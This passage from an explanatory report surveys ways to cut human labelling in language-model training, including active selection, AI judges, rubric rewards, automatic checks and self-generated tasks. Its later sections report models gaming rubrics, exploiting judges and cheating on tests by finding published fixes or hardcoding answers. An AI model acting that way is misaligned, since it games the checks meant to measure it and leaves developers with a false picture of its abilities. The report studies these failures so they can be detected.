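The smaller model did about as well with a tiny fraction of the data, and the larger one improved by 55 to 65%. This fits the earlier evidence that a few labels work best when the model already has most of the ability, though two model sizes can't establish a trend. Both models stopped improving well below the level of agreement among the experts.

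The "10,000x" in the title of Krause and Chang's post is the maximum saving they report for larger models in Google's production systems, but they give no details. In the published experiments, about 400 training examples replaced 100,000 on the easier task, a 250-fold reduction, and about 250 replaced 100,000 on the harder one, a 400-fold reduction.

The financial saving is smaller because experts cost more. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, crowd labels cost $0.083 each, so 100,000 would cost $8,300. The easier ad task used about 650 expert-labelled ads, including those for testing. The experts would therefore be cheaper only if each ad cost less than $12.80 to label, or $6.40 per judgment, since two experts rated every ad.

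Label quality mattered a great deal. The crowdworkers' kappa with the experts was 0.59 on the easier task and 0.41 on the harder one. Krause and Chang found that labels needed a kappa above 0.8 to beat crowdsourced data reliably. This threshold is approximate, because the experts on the harder task fell just short of 0.8 and the larger model still improved.

The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from selection, because the two training sets differed in who labelled the ads as well as in which ads they labelled. About 40% of the selected ads broke the rules, compared with 5% of the ads the crowd labelled. Having the same experts label another random set of ads would have separated these effects. Krause and Chang also tested the crowd-trained models on the selected ads, which were borderline cases of the kind the other models had trained on. The results might differ on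 ordinary ads.

### Comparing answers the reward model can't predict

Asghari and colleagues apply active selection to RLHF. Their policy, a Gemma model with 9 billion weights, writes 16 answers to each prompt. An ensemble of 100 small networks, attached to a single reward model, predicts the winner of every possible pair. The system then requests a judgment on the pair whose predicted probability varies most across the ensemble:

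$$\underset{y,\,y'}{\arg\max}\ \ \text{Var}_i\left[\,p_i(y \succ y' \mid x)\,\right]$$

The system updates the reward model, the ensemble and the policy every 64 judgments. Earlier methods with such frequent updates improved for a while and then collapsed. To prevent this, the team added an "affirmative nudge". The update to an answer is normally proportional to $p - \frac{1}{2}$, where $p$ is the answer's predicted chance of beating another one. The nudge adds a small positive $\epsilon$, making it $p - \frac{1}{2} + \epsilon$, which reinforces every answer slightly more.

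The researchers compared four methods:

| Method | Answers that judges compare | When the policy changes |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | Two random answers from the starting model | Once, after all the judgments |
| Periodic | Two random answers from the latest policy | Every 25,600 judgments |
| Online | Two of 16 answers from the current policy, at random | Every 64 judgments |
| Online with selection | The pair among the 16 that the ensemble disagrees about most | Every 64 judgments |

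With selection, fewer than 20,000 judgments matched the result the offline method achieved with 200,000. Fresh answers and the nudge also contributed to this tenfold saving. The comparison with the ordinary online method is a better test of selection alone, and the team reports a large gain there too.

The 1,000-fold saving in the abstract is an extrapolation. For each method, the team fitted the curve

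$$w(n) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

where $w$ is the win rate against the starting model after $n$ judgments, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. The curves imply that a million judgments with selection would match a billion offline, but the offline data stop at 200,000. The result is also sensitive to the fit. Going from a tenfold saving at 20,000 judgments to a 1,000-fold saving at a million requires $b$ to be about 2.2 times as large with selection as without. If the true ratio were 1.5, the saving at a million judgments would be about 70-fold. Nobody is likely to check, since a billion comparisons at $2.78 each would cost $2.8 billion.

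All of these answers were judged by a simulator instead of people. The simulator, a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices, scored both answers and drew a winner at random according to the Bradley-Terry formula. The random draw imitates some human inconsistency, but not the errors people make when they are tired or misread a long answer. The simulated choices also follow exactly the formula that the system's own reward model assumes. The same simulator measured the final win rates, so if the policy had learned to exploit the simulator's mistakes, those gains would have appeared as improvement.

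Human annotators would also create a scheduling problem, because each batch of questions depends on the answers to the previous one. Collecting 20,000 judgments in batches of 64 requires 313 rounds, which would take six years with the weekly deliveries in Lambert's example contract. Annotators would have to work online while the model trains, or the developer would have to use larger batches and lose some of the benefit.

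### Correcting an AI's likely mistakes

AI labels are cheap enough that a developer can use them for a whole dataset and pay people only to correct mistakes. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, GPT-5.2 labelled about 26,000 comments for $28, or roughly a tenth of a cent each. It is hard, though, to find the mistakes without having people check every label.

*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward model to find suspicious labels. GPT-4o first labels all the comparisons, and the reward model learns from those labels. The system then uses the reward model to score the same comparisons and calculates $\Delta$, the score of the answer GPT-4o chose minus the score of the other one. A large positive $\Delta$ means the label fits the pattern in the other labels. Suppose GPT-4o usually preferred simple answers for children but picked a technical account of the moon landing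 over a simple one. The reward model might score the simple answer 0.8 higher, so $\Delta$ would be −0.8 and the label would look suspicious.

The system automatically reverses the labels with the most negative values, and people judge the next most suspicious ones. A new reward model then learns from the AI labels that seem most reliable and from the human labels, which are repeated four times to give them more weight. The process repeats for several rounds.

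Human labels for a targeted 6% of the comparisons in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of judgments on helpfulness and harmlessness, raised accuracy on new comparisons from 74.7% to 89.6%. On TL;DR, a collection of judgments on summaries of Reddit posts, labels for 7% raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. Per human label, targeting improved accuracy 15.9 times as much as random selection on HH-RLHF and 5.3 times as much on TL;DR. HH-RLHF has 161,000 training comparisons, so labeling 6% (about 9,700) at $2.78 each would cost about $27,000, compared with $448,000 for all of them.

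Finding and correcting a few thousand mistakes had almost no effect when far more remained in the training data. In a test on HH-RLHF that started with labels from the weaker GPT-4o mini, five rounds of the full method raised accuracy from 75.0% to 87.7%. When the researchers neither repeated the human labels nor left out doubtful AI ones, accuracy reached only 75.8%, compared with 75.7% with no human labels at all.

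Xu and colleagues also simulated the human judges. They trained a reward model on all the existing labels in the two datasets, then reversed those that conflicted with its predictions, 25% in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR. They treated the resulting labels as the truth, reasoning that the originals contain many errors, and the revised labels did produce better models. The table shows how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred the answers of a model trained with DPO on each set of labels to those of the SFT model it started from.

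| Labels used for DPO | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o with random human corrections | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o with targeted human corrections | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All human labels, some reversed | 55.7% | 60.2% |
| All human labels, as people gave them | 51.0% | 59.4% |

But a developer would have to buy all the labels before cleaning them this way. The cleaning also makes the experiment easier, because a reward model has already removed many of the labels that a reward model would find hard to learn. In practice, human annotators would have to judge the most confusing comparisons, where they are likely to make more mistakes, and the method would repeat each mistake four times. The 6 to 7% figure is promising, but it probably understates how many human labels the method would need.

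### Written feedback

A comparison conveys at most one bit of information, and a whole-number score from 0 to 100 at most 6.7 bits. A written critique can convey much more, for example, that a story's ending contradicts its opening and that the dialogue is good but there's too little of it. It also gives reasons that may apply to other stories.

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, use an expert's critiques to train a stand-in judge, a language model about as capable as the policy. The policy trains on the judge's scores. Before over-optimization makes the policy much worse, the expert critiques some of its latest answers, the judge learns from the critiques, and training continues.

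They tested this on two tasks that no program can check. Qwen3-8B wrote short stories of about 1,000 words, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for experiments in AI safety research. They measured success by

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{R - R_0}{R_{\max} - R_0}$$

where $R$ is the expert's average score after training, $R_0$ is the score before training, and $R_{\max}$ is the score after training directly on the expert's own scores. Direct training used up to roughly 100,000 expert judgments and raised scores by 39 points out of 100 for stories and 18 points for plans.

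There were two ways to teach the stand-in. Prompting puts the feedback into its instructions, either as examples or as a rubric based on ten of the expert's critiques. Fine-tuning changes its weights so that it writes critiques like the expert's. The table shows savings relative to direct training.

| Stand-in judge | Gap recovered, stories | Gap recovered, plans |
|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 8% | 39% |
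| Prompting | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert samples | about 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on 3,000 samples, then 1,500 a round | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on 20,000 samples, then 10,000 a round | 100%, with 3 times fewer | not tested |

Prompting worked well for stories given how few expert samples it used, but most of the benefit came from the first update. For plans, it did no better than leaving the stand-in's instructions unchanged. Most of the expert samples went to monitoring for over-optimization and choosing between prompts.

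Fine-tuning was much more effective, but it needed a large initial set of critiques. With a small set, it made the stand-in agree less with the expert. At the physician's rates given earlier, but with one opinion per item instead of two, 3,000 hour-long critiques would cost about $1 million, and every later round would add $500,000.

The critiques seem to have been more useful than the scores. A stand-in trained on the critiques alone did as well as one also trained on the scores. When Ye and Benton trained a stand-in on scores alone, using as much data as in the table's last row, over-optimization began within 200 training steps in every round. This is good evidence for written feedback, but the score-only stand-in also gave its verdict without first writing out any reasoning, which may explain part of the difference.

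The "expert" in both tasks was a stronger language model, Claude Opus 4.1 for stories and Opus 4.5 for plans. Its judgments varied, with a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points when Opus 4.1 scored the same story repeatedly. But a language model's critiques may be easier for another model to imitate than a novelist's. Ye and Benton acknowledge that human preferences are more complicated. They also ran each method only once or twice.

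### Why selecting by uncertainty doesn't always help

Ye and Benton also tested different ways of choosing the samples for the stand-in's prompt. They compared random samples with those whose repeated scores varied most and those on which the stand-in and the expert disagreed most. The choice made no difference to how well the stand-in agreed with the expert.

Other studies also disagree about how useful uncertainty is. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reward a policy for exploring kinds of answers that past comparisons haven't covered well, and report consistent improvements over several other methods. But Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found almost no benefit from adding active selection to DPO on a model's own fresh answers. Each round of labelling and training took about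 20 times as long with their selection rule as with random selection.

One explanation is that selection could make little difference in Ye and Benton's test. They chose from about 100 samples, and a prompt could use only 5 to 10 of them. Two prompts written from the same samples differed more from each other than the averages for different selection rules did. They didn't test selection with fine-tuning, which can use thousands of samples.

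Their measure of uncertainty also differed from Asghari and colleagues'. It was the standard deviation of one model's repeated scores for the same story, divided by their average. Such variation can come from randomness in the model's reasoning, which another label won't remove. Dividing by the average also favors low-scoring stories. With a standard deviation of 5, a story that averages 25 points gets an uncertainty of 0.20, and one that averages 75 gets 0.07. The measure can't be the whole explanation, however, because selecting by actual disagreement with the expert didn't help either.

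The value of a label also depends on how training uses it. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) compared rules for choosing which answers from 30 language models an AI judge should label. They used the resulting labels both to fine-tune a model with DPO and to train a separate reward model.

| Rule for choosing the pair | Average gain after DPO | Gain in reward model accuracy |
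|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.6 points | 27.8 points |
| Most uncertain outcome | 1.6 points | 29.7 points |
| Largest plausible difference in quality | 12.0 points | 33.9 points |

Pairs with the most uncertain outcome gave worse DPO results than random pairs. For the reward model, the two were about equally good, with the researchers treating differences under 2 points as noise. Pairs with a large difference in quality were best for both DPO and the reward model, and 5,000 to 10,000 of them produced better DPO results than 60,000 random pairs. Much of that advantage came from AlpacaEval 2, which uses an AI judge. On school maths, these pairs produced a gain of 4.0 points, compared with 2.4 for random pairs.

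A pair of answers is a poor training example for DPO when one wins narrowly or doubtfully. A reward model can use the same comparison to learn the boundary between better and worse answers, then apply it to other answers. Asghari and colleagues' system benefits from separating reward learning from policy training. Its judges see the pair that the ensemble disagrees about most, but the policy also trains on the answers with the highest and lowest estimated rewards.

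Choosing pairs of answers that differ greatly in quality doesn't always help, though. Oh and colleagues first picked the prompts that drew the model's most unpredictable answers, then picked the pairs with the largest gap in implied reward, but this didn't beat random selection. All their answers came from the model in training, so the best and worst probably differed less than they would have among answers from 30 models. Oh and colleagues suggest that fresh answers from a well-trained model are already informative enough for random pairs to work.

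Active selection did have one benefit in these experiments. With random pairs, some training runs of the small model Gemma-2B collapsed. When a safety reward model acted as judge, the model's scores on general benchmarks fell by an average of 9.6 points with random pairs but barely changed with active selection. The differences were much smaller for stronger models.

An algorithm that seeks out uncertainty can also collect labels that don't help it find the best answer. Li and Yan give an example with three possible answers, one worth 1 point and two worth nothing. If the algorithm is uncertain how the two bad answers compare with the good one, it can keep producing the bad ones to learn more about them. Judges then only compare the bad answers with each other, which doesn't reveal that the third is better. Li and Yan prove that one published method has at least a 16% chance of getting stuck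 this way, for a number of rounds that grows exponentially as the KL penalty shrinks. If the maximum reward is ten times the penalty's strength, that number is about 11,000. Their alternative compares an answer from the latest policy with one from the policy before it.

A model may be uncertain about an example because the example is unusual or has no good answer. Margatina and Aletras describe a study of questions about images in which eight active learning methods failed to beat random selection because they kept choosing groups of unusual examples. In another study, on whether one sentence follows from another, removing the hardest-to-learn examples let uncertainty-based selection match and even beat random selection.

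### What a test with real experts would need

Margatina and Aletras argue that a fair test has to run the whole cycle of selecting items, labeling them and retraining the model separately for every selection method, with real annotators. Most researchers instead hide the labels in an already labeled dataset and reveal each one when the method selects that item. This treats all items as equally quick to label, although those that confuse a model often take people longer.

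The difference could cancel out the savings. Suppose the selected items take experts twice as long as random ones, and the developer accepts 60% of the labels instead of 80%. By the earlier cost formula, each usable label costs 2.7 times as much, so selection would have to reduce the number of usable labels needed by more than a factor of 2.7 to save money. A test should therefore record the time spent on every judgment and have a second expert repeat some of them, to see whether agreement is lower on the selected items.

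Simulation can also understate the benefits of active selection. Margatina and Aletras suggest that results on existing datasets may be a lower bound on what it can do with real data. This may be because the people who built those datasets had already removed much of the useless material. Over 99% of the ads in Google's raw stream aren't clickbait, so simply finding more violations is a big improvement on random selection.

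The same experts should label both the selected items and a random set, a comparison missing from Google's experiment. They shouldn't know which items came from which method. The final test should use randomly chosen cases and judges who didn't produce the training labels. It should be fairly large, because a win rate measured on 1,000 comparisons has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and a three-point difference between two models could easily be chance.

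Some studies have already used parts of this design. In *Active Domain Knowledge Acquisition with 100-Dollar Budget* (2025), a physician and four biomedical researchers labelled the data without knowing the study's hypotheses. The study counted the physician's time as five times as expensive as a junior researcher's. In *Human Still Wins over LLM* (2023), experts labelled actively chosen items from four specialist datasets, and after a few rounds the resulting models matched or beat GPT-4 as an annotator. GPT-4 is now an old model, and this comparison doesn't show whether selected labels beat random ones.

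A cheaper option is to pay people to label a whole pool once, then test different selection methods on those labels. The TikTok study's 5,000 human labels cost $416. This approach works for classifying existing posts but not for online RLHF, where the answers that need judging depend on how the policy has changed.

A full test comparing one active method with random selection, with three runs of each and 500 expert labels per run, would need 3,000 labels. These would cost about $2 million at $675 each, but about $38,000 at the $12.80 break-even price for ads. Content moderation is therefore a more realistic place to start than medicine.

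The test should also include training a different model on the finished labels. Margatina and Aletras warn that a set chosen to suit one model can be a poor training set for another. A developer that replaces its model every few months might save money on labels for the first model and then have to buy more for the next.

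## AI judges, rubrics and automatic checks in place of people

Careful selection makes each human label more useful, but people still have to produce the labels. Developers can also use a language model, a written list of criteria or a program in place of human judges. People are then needed less often, and for different work.

Yang and colleagues place these substitutes on a ladder with five levels, according to the human work that training keeps requiring:

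| Level | What people keep supplying | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | A judgment, answer or test for every task | The work can't keep up with new and harder tasks |
| L1 | Standards that a reward model, AI judge or rubric applies to many answers | The standards have biases and gaps |
| L2 | Tasks, but not judgments: the reward comes from the model's agreement with itself or the result of an action | Shared mistakes pass for agreement, and incomplete rules reward the wrong behavior |
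| L3 | Goals, limits and a starting point, while software makes the tasks | Tasks are invalid, too easy, too hard or too alike |
| L4 | Goals, safety limits and independent audits | The model, its tasks and its judge adapt to one another while real performance stalls |

L4 is an ideal. One training process can use several levels. For example, RLHF is at L0 while people compare responses and at L1 once a reward model scores new ones. A maths problem with a known answer is also at L0, even though a program does the scoring, because each new problem needs its own answer.

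### From written principles to labels

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic used about ten written principles and a few examples, instead of human labels about harm, to train an assistant to be harmless.

The researchers started with a model they had trained only to be helpful. When a prompt asked for help getting into a neighbor's wifi, the model recommended an app. The researchers then asked it to identify what was harmful in its answer, and it wrote that hacking invades the neighbor's privacy and may be illegal. When they asked it to rewrite the answer without the harm, it advised against hacking. The critique and rewrite can be repeated several times, with a randomly chosen principle each time. The researchers fine-tuned a pre-trained model on the final versions.

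Reinforcement learning came next. The fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt, and a language model answered a multiple-choice question about which one better fitted a principle. A reward model learned from these choices and from human labels about helpfulness, and the rest was ordinary RLHF.

Crowdworkers preferred models trained on AI labels, which were generated from written principles, to models trained on human labels about harm, but the comparison wasn't quite even. The crowdworkers were told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, whereas the people who produced the earlier human labels had often rewarded evasive replies. The older models were therefore tested against a standard they hadn't been trained to meet. Written principles do have the advantage that a developer can easily revise them and then generate new labels.

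Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, compared AI and human labels more directly. They gave Google's PaLM 2 Large a text and two answers and recorded the probabilities it assigned to the tokens "1" and "2", so a label could be 60% for one answer and 40% for the other. Because the order of the answers can affect a model's choice, they repeated each query with the order reversed and averaged the results. They then trained one small PaLM 2 model with the AI labels and another with the original human labels, and had people evaluate both.

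| Result | AI labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the SFT model's | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful replies preferred to the SFT model's | 63% | 64% |
| Replies rated harmless (SFT model: 64%) | 88% | 76% |

In direct comparisons of summaries and helpful replies, people had no clear preference between the two models. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels were more than ten times cheaper. At that ratio, a $2.78 comparison would cost less than 28 cents. Prices have since fallen, to about a tenth of a cent per comment in the TikTok study.

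AI feedback can also stay up to date with the policy. Instead of using a reward model, which can become outdated as the policy changes, Lee and colleagues had a language model score each new answer from 1 to 10 during training. People preferred the resulting summaries to the SFT model's 74% of the time.

The process still involved people. To find the best instructions for the AI labeler, the team compared its choices with human labels on 3,000 to 4,000 examples per task. The tasks also involved summaries and everyday conversations, which most people can judge, so the results don't show that AI could replace a physician as a labeler.

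### Where AI judges agree with people

An AI judge's agreement with people depends on whose ratings it is compared with. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, used 1,600 summaries that both experts and crowdworkers had rated. One AI judge's scores had a correlation of 0.43 to 0.61 with the three experts' ratings, but only 0.03 to 0.07 with the five crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers' combined ratings were reliable, so they weren't answering at random. The experts' ratings predicted the crowdworkers' no better than the AI's scores did, and making the judge 64 times larger didn't close the gap. The two groups apparently had different standards, so the same judge could be a reasonable replacement for the experts but useless as a replacement for the crowdworkers.

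Clear criteria help AI judges grade as an expert would. *SecRespond* (2026) tests how well AI agents deal with a computer system that attackers have already broken into. A security expert and three AI judges graded the same work with the same rubric, and their agreement was close to perfect (weighted kappa of 0.94), though the AI judges were slightly stricter. Only one expert took part, so it is unclear how closely two experts would have agreed.

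Open-ended judgments are harder to assess. In *EuroExec* (2026), a test of business decisions, an AI judge's scores correlated more strongly with people's scores than those scores did with each other. But the judge rated the best models too high and the worst too low. Correlation doesn't measure this error, because it stays the same if every difference between scores doubles. The AI scores also didn't reflect the range of opinion among the human evaluators.

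AI labels can be poor in specialist fields. In *EvoPool*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini classify relationships between chemicals and proteins in biomedical texts, and its F1 score, averaged over the categories, was 0.28. They also had the same model write short labeling programs and kept those that did well on a small set of human labels. Together, these programs scored 0.58. This approach beat direct AI labeling on seven of eight specialised or complex tasks but did worse at checking scientific claims. GPT-4o-mini is a small, old model, so a current one might narrow the gap.

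#### Shared errors

An average agreement rate can hide the errors that do the most damage in training, which are the ones the judge shares with the model being trained. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges tend to accept wrong answers they would have given themselves, so they overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than they were.

Using a judge from another company only partly solves the problem of shared errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites research on more than 350 models, which found that the larger and more accurate ones make highly correlated errors, even across companies. A better judge makes fewer mistakes, but its remaining mistakes are more likely to match those of the model being trained.

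The e-commerce company Shopify used four AI judges to try to limit judging errors. Its assistant turns merchants' requests into customer searches, but had learned only from successful requests. If a merchant asked for customers who were doctors, which Shopify doesn't record, the assistant wrote a search that found nobody, as if the shop had no such customers. Shopify bought about 1,200 human-labelled examples, half of them showing when to refuse. Adding these directly to the training data helped little, because they often conflicted with the existing labels.

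Shopify then gave the four judges the human labels as examples, and each agreed well with the human labelers (kappa above 0.75). It accepted a label only if all four judges gave the same verdict for consistent reasons. This raised the assistant's score to 79.8%, from 76.2% when the data was merged without this check. Shopify warns that the judges inherit any errors in the human examples, and recommends that a person decide the cases where the judges disagree.

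Requiring judges to agree unanimously works best when their errors are independent. If each of four judges is wrong about 10% of items at random, all four will be wrong about only 1 item in 10,000. But if half of each judge's errors are on the same items, at least 500 items in 10,000 will pass unanimously with the wrong label. No person will see those errors, because the judges agree on them.

### How a rubric becomes a reward

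A rubric replaces one broad question about quality with several narrow ones. An expert can write the criteria once, and an AI judge can apply them to every answer the model gives to that prompt. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, calculate the reward as

$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_j w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if answer $y$ to prompt $x$ meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight. The weight is 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.9 for avoiding a common pitfall, 0.7 for important criteria and 0.3 for optional ones.

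One of their prompts asks how much sodium bicarbonate a man with severe acidosis, a dangerous excess of acid in the blood, should receive in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150 because correcting the acidosis too quickly is risky. The table applies a shortened version of their rubric to two invented answers. Answer A recommends all 780 units, and answer B recommends 150 and explains why, but shows no calculation.

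| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the correct formula | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| Recommends about 150 units over four hours | 1.0 | 0 | 1 |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| Shows the calculation | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Says that the acidosis is severe | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| Covers the risk of correcting it too quickly | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
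| Reward | | 2.7 / 5.3 = 0.51 | 2.6 / 5.3 = 0.49 |

The dangerous answer scores slightly higher because it gains more points for its arithmetic than it loses for its wrong dose. Group-relative training on these two answers would make the dangerous one more likely. Each criterion is sensible, but adding up the points lets an answer's strengths make up for a fatal flaw.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10. This gave the strongest results overall, perhaps because the judge can weigh the criteria differently for each answer, but it makes the reward harder to inspect.

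#### What physicians' rubrics add

HealthBench is a set of 5,000 medical conversations with about 48,000 criteria written by clinicians. Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 3,500 of the conversations and tested it on 1,000 others. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers during training.

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| SFT on expert answers | 20.4% |
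| AI rating from 1 to 10, no rubric | 23.9% |
| AI rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubrics, no reference answers | 32.0% |
| Clinicians' rubrics | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubrics, based on reference answers | 35.9% |

The researchers call the last two scores comparable. The model-written rubrics did impressively well, given that the test used clinicians' criteria like those in the competing training set. But the best model-written rubrics depended on reference answers, which supplied much of the expertise. Without those answers, the score fell by about four points.

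Rubrics can spread the cost of an expert's time over many answers. By the earlier cost formula, an hour of a physician's work costs about $338 with one opinion per item. That is the cost per answer if the physician spends the hour judging a single answer. If the physician spends it writing a rubric instead, and the model answers the prompt 16 times in each of ten passes, the rubric covers 160 answers and the expert cost falls to $2.11 per answer.

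The AI judge adds very little to the cost. In *Autorubric* (2026), judging cost about $12 for 50 training steps, each with 32 prompts and eight answers per prompt, or about a tenth of a cent per answer. The $12 doesn't include the cost of writing the criteria, which came from an existing expert-written set.

### Can models write the criteria?

Model-written rubrics tend to fail when the prompt is flawed. One science question in Gunjal and colleagues' training data is about "immulcifiers", probably a misspelling of "emulsifiers". The model-written rubric awards points for explaining how immulcifiers affect solubility, but none for noticing that the word is wrong.

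In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied such failures with 1,147 pairs of answers. In many pairs, the worse answer looked better because it was longer, better formatted or more confident. Two annotators independently wrote a rubric for each prompt without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer combined their work. The table shows how often AI judges chose the better answer under three conditions.

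| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

In one case, a user asked for code to convert every possible SQL query into another format. The human rubric required the answer to acknowledge that this was unrealistic. The model-written rubric required programming tools the user hadn't requested, and led the judge to prefer an answer that falsely claimed to handle every case. Another user asked for the savings on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The human rubric rewarded asking for the rate, while the model-written one rewarded a correct calculation from an invented rate.

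Extra compute didn't improve accuracy, which fell from 48.0% to 46.8% when GPT-4o-mini generated 32 rubrics instead of four. By contrast, giving Gemini 3 Flash two human criteria raised its accuracy to 75.4%, and giving it eight raised it to 85.3%. The generated rubrics missed about half or more of the human criteria, and most of the criteria they did contain matched none of the human ones.

These results look much worse for model-written rubrics than the HealthBench experiment does, partly because Zhang and colleagues chose difficult cases, including some where judge models had reasoned badly. Their judges also had no reference answers. The two studies are compatible if models can turn an expert's answer into good criteria but often fail to work out on their own what an expert would care about.

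Judges can also make mistakes when the rubric is good. With rubrics written by people, they got 15 to 18% of these comparisons wrong. One judge marked an answer as lacking the complete code that the rubric required, then chose it anyway because it explained the problem better.

Editing AI-drafted rubrics may be a better use of experts' time than writing every rubric from scratch. *ClinAlign* (2026) found that rubrics edited by physicians trained a medical model better than the original AI drafts. The team then used general principles drawn from the edited rubrics to generate rubrics for 16,872 more questions, which brought further gains. In *RUBAS* (2026), which trains AI agents to act safely, human revisions mostly made model-written criteria stricter and more specific.

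### How models game rubrics

Training against a rubric can lead to over-optimization, as can training against a reward model. For example, a long answer has more chances to meet each item on a checklist, and the checklist may have no item that penalizes clutter. To reduce this problem, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) uses a language model to turn rubrics of 20 to 30 narrow items into two to five broader criteria.

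*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes two causes of reward hacking. The judge may wrongly decide that an answer meets a criterion, or the rubric may omit something important. A stronger judge makes fewer errors but can't supply a missing criterion, so reward hacking continues.

Developers can check for judging errors by having a second judge score the same answers, much as Anthropic did with two reward models. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does this every 20 training steps, using a stronger model from a different family. A consistent difference in leniency would keep the gap between the two judges' scores constant. If the training judge's score rises while the other's falls, the model has probably learned to exploit the training judge, though the second judge can also be wrong.

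Another precaution is to use only criteria on which experts agree. *RubricsTree* (2026) trains on a subset of HealthBench with criteria that physicians strongly agreed on, such as when to send someone to emergency care. This makes the reward more consistent but leaves out matters on which good physicians differ.

### Automatic checks

Maths and code need few human labels per answer because one answer key or set of tests can score any number of attempts. If a model makes 16 attempts at each of the 17,000 problems in *DAPO*, a program can score all 272,000 answers without new human judgments.

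The same answer key can also provide labels for individual steps. Yang and colleagues describe Math-Shepherd, a method that stops partway through a solution and has a model finish it several times. If six of eight continuations reach the known answer, the solution so far gets a score of 0.75. Nobody has to read the steps, but these scores can be less reliable than human ones.

In some fields, software can also compute extra training examples from the rules of the task. In *Representation-Aligned Auxiliary Supervision for Language Model Adaptation*, Kim, Sheng and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model with 14 billion weights to find the best move in chess positions. With 100,000 examples of best moves, it was right 20.6% of the time. Adding 200,000 more of these examples raised its accuracy to 22.2%. Adding 200,000 examples about legal moves and the positions they lead to instead, all computed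 from the rules, raised it to 22.6%. The computed examples were therefore as useful as more best-move examples. But few professional tasks have rules as complete as those of chess.

#### When a passed test means nothing

An automatic check rewards anything that passes it. If the tests for a billing program cover only two invoices, a program that stores the two correct totals will pass. Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned models searching for a published solution or looking at later versions of a software project that already contained the fix. The interviewees named resistance to this kind of cheating as the most important quality of a task, even though models had become less prone to it over the previous year.

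Cheating becomes a bigger problem as tasks get harder. If a model solves a task honestly in 4% of attempts and cheats successfully in 1%, one in five passes is a cheat. If honest solutions fall to 0.1% on a harder task while cheating stays at 1%, 91% of passes are cheats, and training on them mostly teaches the model to cheat.

Much of the human work therefore moves from judging answers to writing tasks and finding flaws in the tests that check them. A task writer can run several models on a draft, read the attempts that pass, fix any loopholes and repeat. One researcher told Barber and Denain that task writers need to know the subject, how models behave and how people actually use the software.

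Even tests that work as intended measure only part of what a developer wants. Another researcher pointed out that many programs can pass the same tests, though some are much better designed than others. To assess qualities like design, a developer has to add a rubric or human judgment, both of which have their own weaknesses.

### Models that make their own tasks

If writing tasks is the bottleneck, a model could write its own. R-Zero, a method described by Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, trains two copies of a model. A challenger writes questions, and a solver answers each one several times. The solver's most common answer counts as correct. Apart from a penalty for repetition, the challenger's reward is

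$$1-2\left|\hat p-\tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

where $\hat p$ is the share of the solver's attempts that count as correct. If four of eight attempts do, the reward is 1, and if seven do, it is 0.25. The challenger therefore learns to write questions at the edge of the solver's ability.

Nobody checks whether the most common answer is true, so if five of eight attempts contain the same mistake, training reinforces it. The questions can also become more alike, and performance often stops improving or gets worse.

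Yu and colleagues' method, R-Few, uses human examples to limit this drift. They sampled 1% or 5% of WebInstruct, a collection of 232,000 questions and answers from the web. They give the challenger up to five of these examples before it writes a question. The solver trains only on human and generated questions that it gets right 30 to 70% of the time, and the human ones count double. The table shows average scores on nine tests of maths and general reasoning.

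| Training | Qwen3, 4 billion weights | Qwen3, 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| None after pre-training | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero, no human examples | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few, 1% of the human examples | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% of the human examples | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner, all the human examples | 54.3 | 56.0 |

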